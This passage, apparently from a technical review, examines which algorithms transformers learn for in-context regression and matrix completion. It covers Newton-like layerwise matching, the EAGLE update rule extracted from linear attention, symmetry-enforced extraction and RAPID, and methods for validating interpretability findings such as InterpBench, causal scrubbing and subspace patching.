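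For each prompt, they listed the network's errors after one example, two examples and so on, then listed the errors of a solver stopped after a given number of steps. The cosine similarity of the two lists measures how similar the network's and solver's mistakes are. They then found the number of solver steps that best matched each layer. A second measure, based on the fitted weights, gave the same trends.

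The best overall similarity differed little between Newton's method (0.991) and gradient descent (0.957). The rate of progress across layers separated them more clearly. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of matching gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some individual layers corresponded to hundreds of steps.

They repeated the experiment with inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, with the directions drawn at random for each prompt. If the same directions had always been weak, the network could have learned during training to amplify them, making ordinary gradient descent fast enough. The network's performance still matched 21 Newton iterations, about the same as before, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. That is more than the table gives for a condition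 number of 100, because the random examples are worse conditioned than the distribution they come from.

The test requires accurate measurements because the weak directions account for only about 1% of the variance in y. A network that made no use of them would still have a relative error of just 0.01.

Fu and colleagues do not claim that the network runs Newton's method specifically. BFGS, which also uses curvature information, kept pace with the layers too, whereas conjugate gradient was slower. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. With that construction, 12 layers would allow only four iterations, but the trained network matched 21, so it must do something more efficient than the construction.

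The experiment rules out one or a few plain gradient steps per layer, but not everything that could be called gradient descent. Fu and colleagues cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent matches the speed of Newton's method by approximating the inverse indirectly. A similar dispute concerns the update rule that Lutz and colleagues extracted from their network, which also depends only logarithmically on the condition number.

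*A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (2026) offers more direct evidence because it measures the conditioning inside a 30-layer transformer instead of matching a solver to the network's outputs. The median condition number started above 3,000 and fell below 10 at the best layer, so this network improves the conditioning of its data as it goes, as GD++ does. The condition number sometimes rose again, particularly near the end, which makes sense because training rewards only the final prediction.

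### Rules from a low-rank family

In these experiments, the rule could point in any direction. Takanami and colleagues studied the case where the weights w of every training rule lie in the same hidden r-dimensional subspace of the D input dimensions. The low rank is a property of the set of rules. The inputs still vary in all D directions, and each prompt matrix still has rank D. A network that learned the subspace could ignore the components of the input outside it.

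The theory predicts a sharp transition where r equals the number of distinct training rules. With 20 training rules, the network can learn a 10-dimensional subspace, because 20 random vectors from that subspace are enough to span it. Twenty vectors can't span a 30-dimensional subspace, so some directions never appear in training. The table gives the values of the formulas for D = 40, with 20 training rules, 160 noiseless examples in each test prompt and very long training prompts, on a scale where guessing zero scores 1.

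| Rank of the family (r) | Error on the training rules | Error on new rules from the family | Error on rules outside the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Up to rank 20, the network does as well on new rules from the family as on its training rules, so it has learned the family's structure. Above rank 20, it still does equally well on the training rules but much worse on new ones. Learning the structure also hurts performance on unrestricted rules, which is worst when the family is simplest.

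The transition gives little information about how the network solves each prompt. Least squares would have no error with 160 noiseless examples, but this network's error is at least 0.08. In the regime where it learns the structure, it approximately averages y times x over the examples and projects the result onto the learned subspace. The transition comes from what the network can learn from the training rules, much as the number of training sums limits what a network can learn about an addition table.

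These results are theoretical and apply to a single layer of linear attention in the limit of very large dimensions. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which includes a non-rigorous step, but simulations with D = 40 agreed well with the predictions. With training prompts of realistic length, the change is gradual. Takanami and colleagues also trained a one-layer softmax network with D = 20. Like the linear model, it did better on simpler families, but it showed no sharp transition and did worse than guessing zero on rules outside the family. They suggest that the sharp transition might need longer prompts, but did not test this.

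### Agreement outside the training distribution

Two solvers can agree on every prompt from the tested distribution and still differ elsewhere. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) reports an example in a linear transformer that applies its layer several times before answering. Training with more repetitions moved the network toward a general gradient descent solver and improved its results on unfamiliar data, even though the loss on familiar data was already zero.

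Akyürek and colleagues don't answer this objection, because they measured agreement on prompts drawn from the training distribution. Fu and colleagues answer it only in part. A transformer is much less likely to match a solver layer by layer by accident than to match only its final answer, but their training and test prompts also came from the same distribution, including in the badly conditioned case. That experiment is a training sweep, so it shows that a transformer can learn to handle poor conditioning, but not that one trained on well-conditioned inputs would handle it.

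Garg and colleagues trained a network on inputs that varied equally in all directions, then tested it on prompts in which the variance in direction i was proportional to 1/i², giving a condition number of 400. The network matched least squares up to 10 examples, after which its error stopped falling. Its accuracy also depended on the scale of the inputs. With 40 examples, its error was 0.30 when they shrank the inputs to a third and 0.58 when they tripled them, while least squares is exact at any scale. Tripling the linear function's weights instead gave an error of 0.028.

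So the network doesn't compute least squares in general, but it might still run an iterative solver. Gradient descent with a fixed step size also overshoots on larger inputs and converges slowly on smaller ones, but it handles rescaled weights. The network could also fail this way because its layers had never received inputs of that size, and the errors alone don't distinguish these explanations.

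von Oswald and colleagues answer the objection best. Their one-layer network matched gradient descent on rescaled inputs, including where both failed, and its weights matched as well. The deeper networks also followed GD++ outside the training range, though only the two-layer network, which applies the same layer twice, passed the averaging test on the weights as well. All of this evidence is strongest for linear attention, since the agreement was weaker with softmax.

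Another way to tell solvers apart is to find prompts that break one and try them on another. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a 2024 study that did this for linear regression. Adversarial prompts transferred poorly between transformers and classical solvers, and between transformers trained from different random starting weights. If these networks all ran the same textbook algorithm, a prompt that breaks one should usually break the others.

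Researchers interpret the evidence differently. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) says that the solvers found in transformers are basically gradient descent, since attention naturally computes the products that gradient descent needs. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), which constructs a transformer that outputs the least squares solution, says it is still unclear whether training produces gradient descent. The second view fits the results for deep softmax networks better, because nobody has matched their weights to a solver.

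## An algorithm extracted from the weights: masked-block completion

A network's weights are easier to read when its attention is linear. Lutz and colleagues trained a linear-attention network on a restricted form of matrix completion, then simplified its weights until only an explicit update rule remained. They call the rule EAGLE (Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation). Algorithm extraction gives stronger evidence than comparing outputs does, because the extracted rule specifies what each layer should compute, which researchers can check.

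### A single missing block

The training matrices have 20 rows, 20 columns and rank 10. A line after row 18 and another after column 18 divide each matrix into four blocks, with A and C on top and B and D below. A is 18 × 18, and D, the 2 × 2 block in the bottom right corner, is hidden. The network therefore has to fill in four entries out of 400, always in the same places. Because A has the same rank as the whole matrix, the visible blocks determine the answer:

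D = B A⁺ C.

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. It undoes A along the directions with nonzero singular values and maps the other directions to zero. If A is invertible, A⁺ is the ordinary inverse, and the formula is the same one that completes an entry of a rank-r matrix from an r × r block.

The matrices are deliberately ill-conditioned, with condition numbers around 1,000. Half of them contain noise with variance 0.01. Training took 20,000 steps, each on 1,024 new matrices.

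Each token is a whole row of the matrix, entered as a list of 20 numbers with zeros in place of the masked block D. The network therefore doesn't have to learn, as BERT did, that its inputs are numbers or which numbers share a row. It has no position embeddings or MLPs, and a fixed mask lets every row attend only to the 18 complete rows.

### Simplifying the weights

Two 20 × 20 matrices determine what a linear attention head does. The product of the query and key weights sets how strongly one row contributes to the update of another, and the product of the value and projection weights sets what it contributes. A layer with one head therefore has 800 numbers to explain.

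Lutz and colleagues first reduced the number of attention heads from eight per layer to one, which had little effect on the test error. They then set small weights to zero and replaced each group of nearly equal weights with a single shared value, checking that the predictions stayed accurate. The query-key and value-projection matrices both turned out to be almost diagonal. The query-key diagonal has a single value, α₁, for the 18 columns of A and B, and zero for the last two columns. The value-projection diagonal has α₂ for the first 18 columns and α₃ for the last two. The pattern was the same across ten training runs.

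Three numbers therefore describe a layer, and the calculation uses only the products α₁α₂ and α₁α₃. Multiplying out the blocks gives the EAGLE update:

A ← A − ηρ A Aᵀ A

B ← B − ηρ B Aᵀ A

C ← C − γρ A Aᵀ C

D ← D + γρ B Aᵀ C

Here ρ is 1 divided by the square of A's largest singular value, η and γ are constants, and D starts at zero. The last line uses the sign from the paper's proofs. The printed pseudocode has a minus sign there, which would produce −D.

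The constant η is the most informative part of the rule. If it were zero, A and B would never change, and the other two lines would be ordinary gradient descent. The network could have learned η = 0, but its trained weights correspond to η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9.

The rest of the rule's form is less surprising, because rotating the columns of A and B together, so that each new column is a mixture of the old ones, doesn't change the distribution of the training matrices. There is therefore no reason to weight any column or mixture of columns differently, and equal values on the diagonal weight them all the same. With one linear head per layer, the model has little left to learn except the step sizes.

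### How the update fills the block

Without noise, each incomplete row is a linear combination of the complete ones, so B = WA for some matrix W, and the answer is D = WC. The update multiplies A and B on the right by the same matrix, so B = WA stays true. It also adds W times whatever C loses to D, so D + WC never changes. Once C has shrunk to zero, D is the answer.

In the 3 × 3 matrix with rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 0.1, 1) and (2, 0.3, ?), the third row is twice the first plus three times the second, so the missing entry is 5. The top-left 2 × 2 block, A, has singular values 1 and 0.1. The strong direction (singular value 1) contributes 2 to the missing entry, and the weak direction (singular value 0.1) contributes 3. The table shows the estimate of this entry from EAGLE with η = 1/3 and γ = 1, and from gradient descent with η = 0 and γ = 1.

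| Updates | EAGLE | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 2.54 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 3.92 | 2.18 |
| 8 | 4.98 | 2.23 |

Both methods get the strong direction right in the first update. After that, gradient descent is slow in the weak direction, as it is on any badly conditioned problem, while EAGLE speeds up.

EAGLE speeds up because it changes A. With η = 1/3, the first update turns the singular value 1 into 1 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.667, and 0.1 into 0.1 × (1 − 0.01/3) = 0.0997. The condition number of A falls from 10 to about 6.7. Both values shrink, but ρ compensates for this in the next update. After seven updates the condition number is 1.04, so the two singular values are nearly equal.

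The updates are even more effective on singular values that are already close together. For example, values of 1 and 0.9 become 0.667 and 0.657, which cuts their ratio from 1.11 to 1.015.

### How closely the rule matches the network

Lutz and colleagues checked the rule by comparing its blocks with the network's state after each of four layers. In the main setting, the two differed by at most 6 × 10⁻⁴, which the researchers describe as reproducing the network's exact activations. The difference was largest after the second layer and smallest after the fourth.

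"Exact" is too strong, because this figure is a mean squared difference and corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.02 per entry, while the entries of the original matrices are typically around 0.3. A and B also shrink from layer to layer, so the relative difference is larger in later layers. Replacing the learned step sizes with a fixed relation between them gave predictions with a squared error of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ relative to the network's, and the network's own squared error relative to the correct answer was about 1 × 10⁻³. The rule is therefore closer to the network than the network is to the correct answer, but the two errors are of similar size.

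This is still much better evidence than anyone has for BERT, because the rule has almost no adjustable parameters and matches both the transformer's intermediate states and its outputs.

EAGLE, the standalone algorithm, calculates ρ separately for every matrix, but the network's step sizes are fixed in its weights. Lutz and colleagues found that these step sizes fit the largest singular value that typically occurs in a training batch. This probably explains why the trained value of η is about 1, although the convergence proof uses 1/3. For a matrix whose largest singular value is 58% of that maximum, a step size of 1 set for the maximum acts like 1/3.

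For a matrix at the maximum, η = 1 would reduce the largest singular value to zero in the first layer, so later layers could no longer correct the answer in the corresponding direction. The network should therefore fail on matrices with unusually large singular values. Lutz and colleagues attribute occasional spikes in the training loss to such matrices, on which the learned solver doesn't converge.

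### Restricting communication and width

Lutz and colleagues also trained the network under two constraints. In the distributed version, the columns of A and B are split across several machines, each with one attention head. A head can compare rows using only its own machine's columns, but nothing restricts what it sends to the other machines. The trained heads sent only the changes they computed for C and D. Each machine runs the EAGLE update on its own columns, and the machines then average the results for C and D.

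The number of updates needed now also depends on a diversity index, which measures how well the machines' columns jointly cover all directions. The paper states that this index is 1 when the machines' columns are orthogonal to each other. Under the paper's definition, however, the index would be 1/M for M machines that split the space between them, and the theorem would then allow the number of updates to grow with M. The reported finding that the number of machines makes no difference therefore needs qualification.

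The other constraint limits the query and key weights to a width of 5, so the network can no longer use all 18 columns of A separately. It learned to mix them into five random-looking combinations and apply the same update to those. The extracted rule matched this network best, with a mean squared difference of at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. But the rule also includes an 18 × 5 mixing matrix for each layer, so it is less of a simplification than the main network's rule, which has only three numbers per layer.

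The researchers emphasize that the same algorithm emerged in all three settings. The architecture and the symmetry of the data largely determine the form of the update, so this agreement is weaker evidence than three independent discoveries would be.

### Sweeps on the algorithm

By the main theorem, with η = 1/3 and γ = 1, the number of updates EAGLE needs grows with the logarithm of A's condition number. At first, each update reduces the condition number by a roughly constant factor. Once the condition number is close to 1, each update approximately squares its distance from 1. The next table gives the number of updates needed to bring the error in the weakest direction below a hundredth of its initial value.

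| Condition number of A | Gradient steps | EAGLE updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 459 | 8 |
| 100 | 46,050 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 million | 20 |

These condition numbers are for A. For in-context regression, the relevant matrix was S, whose condition number is the square of A's, so the first line corresponds to a condition number of 100 for S.

Lutz and colleagues confirmed the logarithmic growth by varying the condition number from 100 to 100,000. Most of these experiments used a 240 × 240 block A. They also tried reduced-rank matrices, 1,920 × 1,920 blocks, and several other distributions, including heavy-tailed and sparse ones. EAGLE has no rank setting because directions with a singular value of zero stay at zero and don't affect the answer.

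These sweeps tested only the extracted algorithm, EAGLE, not the transformer. They show that EAGLE is a good general method, but not that the trained network generalizes in the same way. The evidence about the network comes from 20 × 20 matrices of rank 10, with and without noise.

At a step size of 1/3, four updates reduce a large condition number only about fivefold, so a four-layer network can't follow EAGLE to convergence on a matrix with a condition number of 1,000. However, the researchers found that stopping EAGLE early gave more stable answers on noisy matrices, where the exact formula BA⁺C inverts directions that contain mostly noise.

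It would be easy to test the network itself at different ranks and condition numbers, because changing them doesn't change the shape of the input. The rule predicts the network's error on every matrix, including those where four layers are too few. If the measured errors matched these predictions at ranks outside the training data, that would be strong evidence that the network runs this algorithm in general. The number of columns is harder to vary because it sets the size of the weight matrices. One could construct larger weight matrices with the same diagonal values, but that would again test the algorithm instead of the trained network.

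EAGLE is not an obvious replacement for standard solvers. With a condition number of 10,000, it took about 100 times fewer iterations than conjugate gradient, but each iteration multiplies matrices together, while conjugate gradient multiplies a matrix by a vector. A direct solver takes about as much arithmetic as a few EAGLE updates. The researchers claim only that EAGLE matches direct solvers up to a logarithmic factor.

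### Is it gradient descent?

For a single missing entry, EAGLE is the same update that von Oswald and colleagues had called GD++. Lutz and colleagues say that earlier work described this update as preconditioned gradient descent, in which the network improves the conditioning of the data and then takes a gradient step.

They reject this label for two reasons. First, gradient descent searches for a parameter, in this case W, but nothing in the network's training refers to one. The network receives a matrix with a gap and returns numbers for the gap. Second, the network has no separate conditioning phase, since every layer improves A and updates the answer together. If you rescale A after each update so that its largest singular value is 1, its update becomes

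A ← ½ (3I − A Aᵀ) A,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the Newton–Schulz iteration, a classical method for approximating matrix inverses. Lutz and colleagues therefore describe EAGLE as a Newton–Schulz loop wrapped around a direct prediction.

The second reason is convincing as a description of the layers. The first is weaker, because the paper's appendix gives an equivalent version of EAGLE that does update a parameter:

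W ← W − γρ (W A − B) Aᵀ.

This is exactly a gradient step for the squared error of WA as a prediction of B, computed with the current A and B. Multiplying W by the original C gives the same D as EAGLE after every update. So the network's calculation can also be described as gradient descent on data that the network improves as it goes, and the weights don't determine which description is better.

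The two sides agree on the arithmetic, so the algorithm's name matters less than its behavior. The trained network is not running plain gradient descent, because η is nonzero.

### Enforcing symmetry in softmax networks

Extraction worked here because the trained weights were almost diagonal. The weights of softmax networks usually have no such visible pattern. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, suggest that this is partly because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. In many tasks, the order of the input features and the names of the classes don't matter, but ordinary training doesn't force a network to treat all features alike or all classes alike.

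The task is in-context classification. Each prompt contains 64 labeled points with seven features and three possible classes, followed by a new point to classify. The network uses softmax attention with one head per layer and no MLPs. During training, the features and classes were shuffled at random before each attention layer, and the shuffle was reversed afterward. The weights could have compensated for a fixed shuffle, but using a new one every time forced the network to learn weights that work for any order of features and classes. After training, the weights were so symmetric that the shuffling was no longer necessary.

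They call this layerwise symmetry enforcement. It left a pattern simple enough to describe with four numbers per layer. In the extracted rule, each labeled point attends to other points with similar features or the same label:

attention = softmax(α X Xᵀ + γ Y Yᵀ),

where X holds the features and Y the labels. Each layer then adds a multiple of the attention-weighted averages to both X and Y. Points in the same class move together, the classes move apart, and the new point drifts toward one of them. This resembles mean shift, a classical clustering method, more than it resembles gradient descent on a fixed set of points.

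The rule suggests that unlabeled points should help, because they show where the clusters are. With eight labeled points per prompt, adding unlabeled ones raised accuracy from about 75% to over 80%. The gain disappeared when the researchers replaced the unlabeled points with random noise. The result shows that such networks can learn to use unlabeled points, but the researchers trained a new network for this task, so they didn't test what the original network would do with them.

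### Does enforcing symmetry change what the network learns?

The symmetric network is trained separately, so its weights are not a simplified version of the ordinary network's weights. An algorithm extracted from it explains the ordinary network only if both learned the same method. The researchers ran several checks:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of small changes to the new point | Rank correlation above 0.95 |
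| Influence of each labeled point on the prediction | Rank correlation about 0.8 |
| Probability of the correct class, averaged over five training runs | R² above 0.98 |
| Extracted four-number rule against the ordinary network | R² about 0.9 |

The ordinary and symmetric networks resembled each other about as much as two ordinary networks with different random starting weights did. The same comparison on two different prompts gave a correlation near zero. The accuracy of the ordinary and symmetric networks also stayed nearly the same in sweeps over depth, number of examples, number of features and the gap between classes.

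These checks are more demanding than comparing accuracy, particularly the one that measures which examples influence the answer, but they all compare how outputs depend on inputs, and none compares hidden states. Lutz and colleagues conclude that symmetry changes only how the weights express the algorithm, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Two good classifiers may agree closely on the same prompt even if they work differently. Comparing two different prompts doesn't address that, because any sensible classifier would respond to the change of prompt. A better control would apply the same measures to the ordinary network and logistic regression. If those two agreed almost as well, the high correlations would be weak evidence about the algorithm.

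Averaging over five runs also removes differences between individual networks, so the R² of 0.98 measures what the runs have in common. The extracted rule, with an R² of 0.9, leaves about a tenth of the variance in the ordinary network's predictions unexplained.

The method can reveal only algorithms that respect the chosen symmetry. If an ordinary network solves a task by treating some features differently from others, enforcing symmetry would prevent that solution. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether transformers sometimes need to break symmetry.

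### Linear systems and the origin of RAPID

*A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* applies symmetry enforcement to linear systems Xw = y with 15 equations and 15 unknowns. The network receives X, y and a new row x, and must predict x · w. It has 30 layers of softmax attention with one head each. Each layer uses random rotations instead of shuffles, which mix the equations with one another and the unknowns with one another.

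Two numbers per layer were enough to approximate the trained network, one for the strength of the attention and one for the size of the update. Replacing the weights with this two-number form gave predictions that matched the network's with an R² above 0.98. This R² is a squared correlation, which is unaffected by a constant error in scale, but the mean squared error also changed by only 0.0064, where predicting zero gives an error of 1.

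The simplified layer multiplies X and y on the left by the same matrix, so if Xw = y held before, it still holds afterward. Each layer therefore replaces the system with an equivalent one that is usually better conditioned, which accounts for the falling condition numbers inside this network.

Adding rows together can lower a matrix's condition number. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1) has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, so its condition number is 19. Adding half of each row to the other, then doing the same with the columns, changes the eigenvalues to 0.475 and 0.225 and lowers the condition number to about 2.1. The negative entries mean that the two rows largely oppose each other, so adding them cancels the part they share.

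RAPID is a standalone algorithm based on this idea. It rotates the matrix at random, finds the smallest off-diagonal entry in each row, and adds a small multiple of the corresponding row and column. On synthetic 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, 500 steps reduced the condition number from about 10,000 to between 5 and 6. On 31 matrices from real applications, the average condition number fell from about 95,000 to 4,600, and conjugate gradient then needed about 41 iterations on average instead of 266.

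Several parts of RAPID did not come from the trained weights. The network averages over all rows with softmax attention, while RAPID selects one. Most of the network's step sizes are close to 1, but RAPID's are much smaller. The researchers also chose a faster rotation and excluded the diagonal entries. Their convergence proof covers an idealized version with a different row-selection rule, which did much worse in practice. RAPID's success therefore shows that looking inside a transformer can suggest a useful algorithm, but it adds little to the evidence about what the transformer computes.

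Symmetry enforcement also plays a different role in this network. In the classification network, shuffling the features and reversing the shuffle has no effect once the weights are symmetric. Here, rotating the equations changes the result even when the network's own weights are perfectly symmetric, because softmax gives different weights after a rotation. The random rotations are part of the calculation, so RAPID keeps them as its mixing step. The paper compares its two-number rule only with a network trained under rotations, and it doesn't compare that network with an ordinary one, so the R² of 0.98 can't show that an ordinary softmax transformer solves linear systems this way.

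### Block masking and scattered masking

EAGLE is the most explicit algorithm yet extracted from a matrix completion network, but it solves a different problem from the one the BERT network solves. When one fixed block is missing, completion reduces to regression, and in-context regression amounts to filling in a single missing corner. Lutz and colleagues make this connection, pointing out that BA⁺C gives the ordinary least squares predictions.

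Scattered missing entries don't reduce to a single regression, because there may be no complete block A to learn from. Take the rank-1 matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9), and hide both 2s and the 9. The visible entries still determine all three, and the 9, for instance, is 3 × 3 ÷ 1. But if you put zeros in the gaps and run EAGLE with A as the top left 2 × 2 block, that block is now (1, 0) and (0, 4), and the estimate for the corner converges to

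3 × 3 ÷ 1 + 6 × 6 ÷ 4 = 18.

EAGLE treats the zeros as real entries and returns twice the correct value. It also never fills in the hidden 2s, because its updates to A only improve the conditioning.

A network could still apply the block formula to each missing entry separately. In a 7 × 7 matrix of rank 2 with 30% of the entries hidden, a missing entry has on average about 13 combinations of two other rows and two other columns where all eight entries the formula uses are visible. But the suitable rows and columns vary with the missing entry and the mask, so BERT would need a way to find them. EAGLE has no such step because its block is always in the same position.

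A method for scattered entries could also use a regression solver as one component. Alternating minimization, for example, solves many small regressions, and a network could use something like EAGLE for those. BERT's row and column heads are consistent with this and with many other methods, but there is no evidence for it from BERT's weights. Even if BERT used such a solver, there is no reason to expect its weight matrices to be nearly diagonal, because they act on learned embeddings of about 2,000 number tokens.

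The published experiments keep the missing block in the same place. An intermediate experiment would train the linear-attention network on matrices with scattered gaps and repeat the extraction. A second input marking the visible entries would let the network distinguish a gap from a true zero. If the weights still simplified, the resulting rule would be a more relevant candidate than EAGLE for the algorithm BERT uses.

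## How to check that the test itself works

EAGLE came close to its network's hidden states after every layer, but a good match is more convincing if we know how often the same analysis would match a wrong rule equally well. To find out, researchers can analyze networks whose algorithm they already know, or compare several networks that should give the same answer.

### Planting a known algorithm

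*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles short programs into transformer weights. Instructions that change each position separately become MLPs, and instructions that average over selected positions become attention heads. For example, one program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each x with a 1, and an attention head averages the marks. Each variable has its own place in the hidden state, so someone who knows the program can see every step.

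Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so they trained networks to contain known procedures. They assigned each step of a program to a particular head or MLP, and during training they repeatedly replaced one component's output with its output on another input. If the component had a step assigned to it, the network's answer had to change exactly as the program's would. Otherwise, the answer had to stay the same. The collection has 86 networks, and the main evaluation used 16.

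On these 16, they compared five methods for finding which components and connections a network uses. ACDC tests connections by patching and removes those with little effect. A randomly chosen recovery score from ACDC has a 0.91 probability of being higher than one from edge attribution patching, a faster method based on gradients. The probability is 0.74 against a method that learns which components to keep. An improved gradient method did about as well as ACDC (0.56, where 0.5 means no difference). An earlier comparison, which relied partly on a circuit that people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and the method that learns which components to keep.

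The benchmark also shows that a correct explanation can fail an ablation test. One network outputs the fraction of x's, a number between 0 and 1. When the researchers replaced everything outside the planted procedure with its average value, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of their original values, 29% stayed within 0.1, and 84% stayed within 0.25. The 14 classification networks did better, with accuracies between 63% and 100%. Matrix completion also requires numerical outputs, so a failed ablation there is weak evidence against a hypothesis.

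The result also depends on the type of ablation. One network compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets. For at least half of the components outside the procedure, setting that component alone to zero changed most of the network's outputs. Replacing the same components with their averages, or with their outputs on another input, had almost no effect. The networks had been trained with replacements from other inputs, which gives that type of test an advantage here.

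These scores measure whether a method finds the right components, which is only part of identifying an algorithm. A method could find every row and column head in a planted matrix solver without showing whether the solver uses alternating minimization or gradient descent.

### Repeating the analysis across training runs

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for features that independently trained networks share. The simplest experiment trained three one-layer transformers, with hidden states of 64 numbers, to predict the next symbol in a sequence. There were four possible symbols in a fixed cycle, and at each step the current symbol repeated with probability 0.75 or was otherwise followed by the next in the cycle. The best possible accuracy is 75%, and random guessing gives 25%.

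The method finds directions in the hidden state that vary between inputs and affect the output. In each network, three directions were enough, and Schiffman calls the space they span an algorithmic core. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8%, the same as the full network's, so the core is sufficient. Removing it cut accuracy to 24–26%, so it is also necessary.

The networks' weights had almost nothing in common and their cores were nearly perpendicular, but the cores held almost the same information in different coordinates. Canonical correlation, which finds the best-matching linear combinations of two sets of numbers, gave correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93 to 0.96 for the three dimensions.

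Some of this agreement can arise by chance. In a follow-up with 12 networks, random three-dimensional subspaces reached 0.89 for the first correlation and 0.65 for the second. Only the third correlation clearly separated trained cores (0.95) from random subspaces (0.16) and from cores of untrained networks (0.45).

Schiffman also fitted a linear map from the core's state at one symbol to its state at the next. The map's eigenvalues matched those of the random process that generated the sequences. This match doesn't show that the networks model the process, because a core that records only the latest symbol would produce it too. The fitted map would then describe how symbols follow each other in the data, which gives it the same eigenvalues. Agreement across runs therefore shows that networks store the same information, but they may compute it differently. Completion networks that all store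 row factors could also differ in how they compute them.

Networks trained on addition modulo 53 agreed less closely. All three represented addition as rotations but used different sets of rotations. As training continued with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions because the networks spread the calculation over more equivalent rotations. The number of dimensions needed to keep a network working stayed about the same, but the number that had to be removed before it failed rose sharply.

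### How many explanations pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a single network, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried two strategies:

- Starting from the network, they looked for parts that give the right answers on their own, then for logic gates that each neuron in the part could be computing. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.
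- Starting from an algorithm, they looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate results, and tested each match by swapping values between inputs. Two candidate algorithms gave 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second.

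XOR probably exaggerates the problem because it has only four distinct inputs, apart from noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The counts fell when a network had to learn up to four gates at once. A matrix completion network can be tested on unlimited new matrices, which should exclude many more explanations. But no amount of data can distinguish between two descriptions of the same arithmetic, such as the gradient descent and Newton–Schulz accounts of EAGLE.

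Méloux and colleagues discuss the idea that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behavior and helps people control it. That is reasonable for practical purposes, but we still wouldn't know which algorithm the network runs. They also discuss preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the choice to one. They also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

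Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found similar ambiguity in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the task of copying a token from earlier in the text. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits, which are sets of components and connections that can largely do a task on their own. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but the connections specific to one group also helped on the others. Even repeated searches under the same conditions returned different circuits. Two completion networks that appear to use different heads may therefore use the same algorithm.

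They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized pair, depending on a cue. In six of these networks, direct ablations had confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the circuit tests detected the difference.

### When patching misleads

A subspace patch replaces only some directions of a hidden state, such as those that seem to hold a row's factors. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how such a patch can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. This can happen when the patched subspace combines two directions, one that carries the information but doesn't affect the output and one that can affect the output but normally stays constant.

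For example, suppose a network should output x, which is either 1 or −1. Its hidden state contains three numbers, p = x, q = 0 and s = x, and its output is s + 2q. Because q is 0, the output normally comes from s alone. Suppose we then patch an input with x = −1 along the direction in which p and q increase equally, using an input with x = 1. The patch raises p + q from −1 to 1 by adding 1 to each, so p goes from −1 to 0 and q from 0 to 1. Since s is still −1, the output changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, as if the patch had found where the network stores x.

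Patching p or q separately has no effect, which exposes the mistake. Comparing the patched state with ordinary ones also exposes it, because q is never 1 in normal use. Both checks are worth running whenever row factors are swapped in a completion network.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter test. Researchers use a hypothesis about a network to predict which internal states can be swapped between inputs without changing the network's behavior, then make those swaps to check the prediction. Redwood Research tried the method on a small language model and on a network that checks whether brackets balance.

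Patching one intermediate state could distinguish two ways of computing the missing entry bc/a in a 2 × 2 matrix of rank 1. Let a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, so the missing entry is 6. We then replace the intermediate state with the one from a matrix where a = 2, b = 2 and c = 6. If the network computes c/a first, the state holds 3 for both matrices, so the answer should stay 6. If it computes bc first, the replacement state holds 12 instead of 6, and dividing by a = 1 gives 12. Patching all of BERT's heads between X and −X could not reveal such a difference, because the architecture guarantees the result.

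A hypothesis can also pass because it is vague. In the extreme case, the claim that every internal detail matters permits no swaps, so nothing can refute it. A useful hypothesis must permit many swaps, and those swaps must preserve the behavior.

Geiger (2025) treats activation patching, causal scrubbing and related methods as parts of one theory, causal abstraction, which maps a network's internal states to the variables of a simpler algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove under reasonable assumptions that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm. Most studies avoid this by using linear maps, which assumes that the network stores the variables linearly. Researchers should therefore decide which maps to allow before they test an algorithm.

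### A protocol for a controlled sweep

None of the sweeps described so far combines these checks. The protocol proposed below is based on the studies above and on the confounds in the BERT sweeps. Nobody has carried it out yet.

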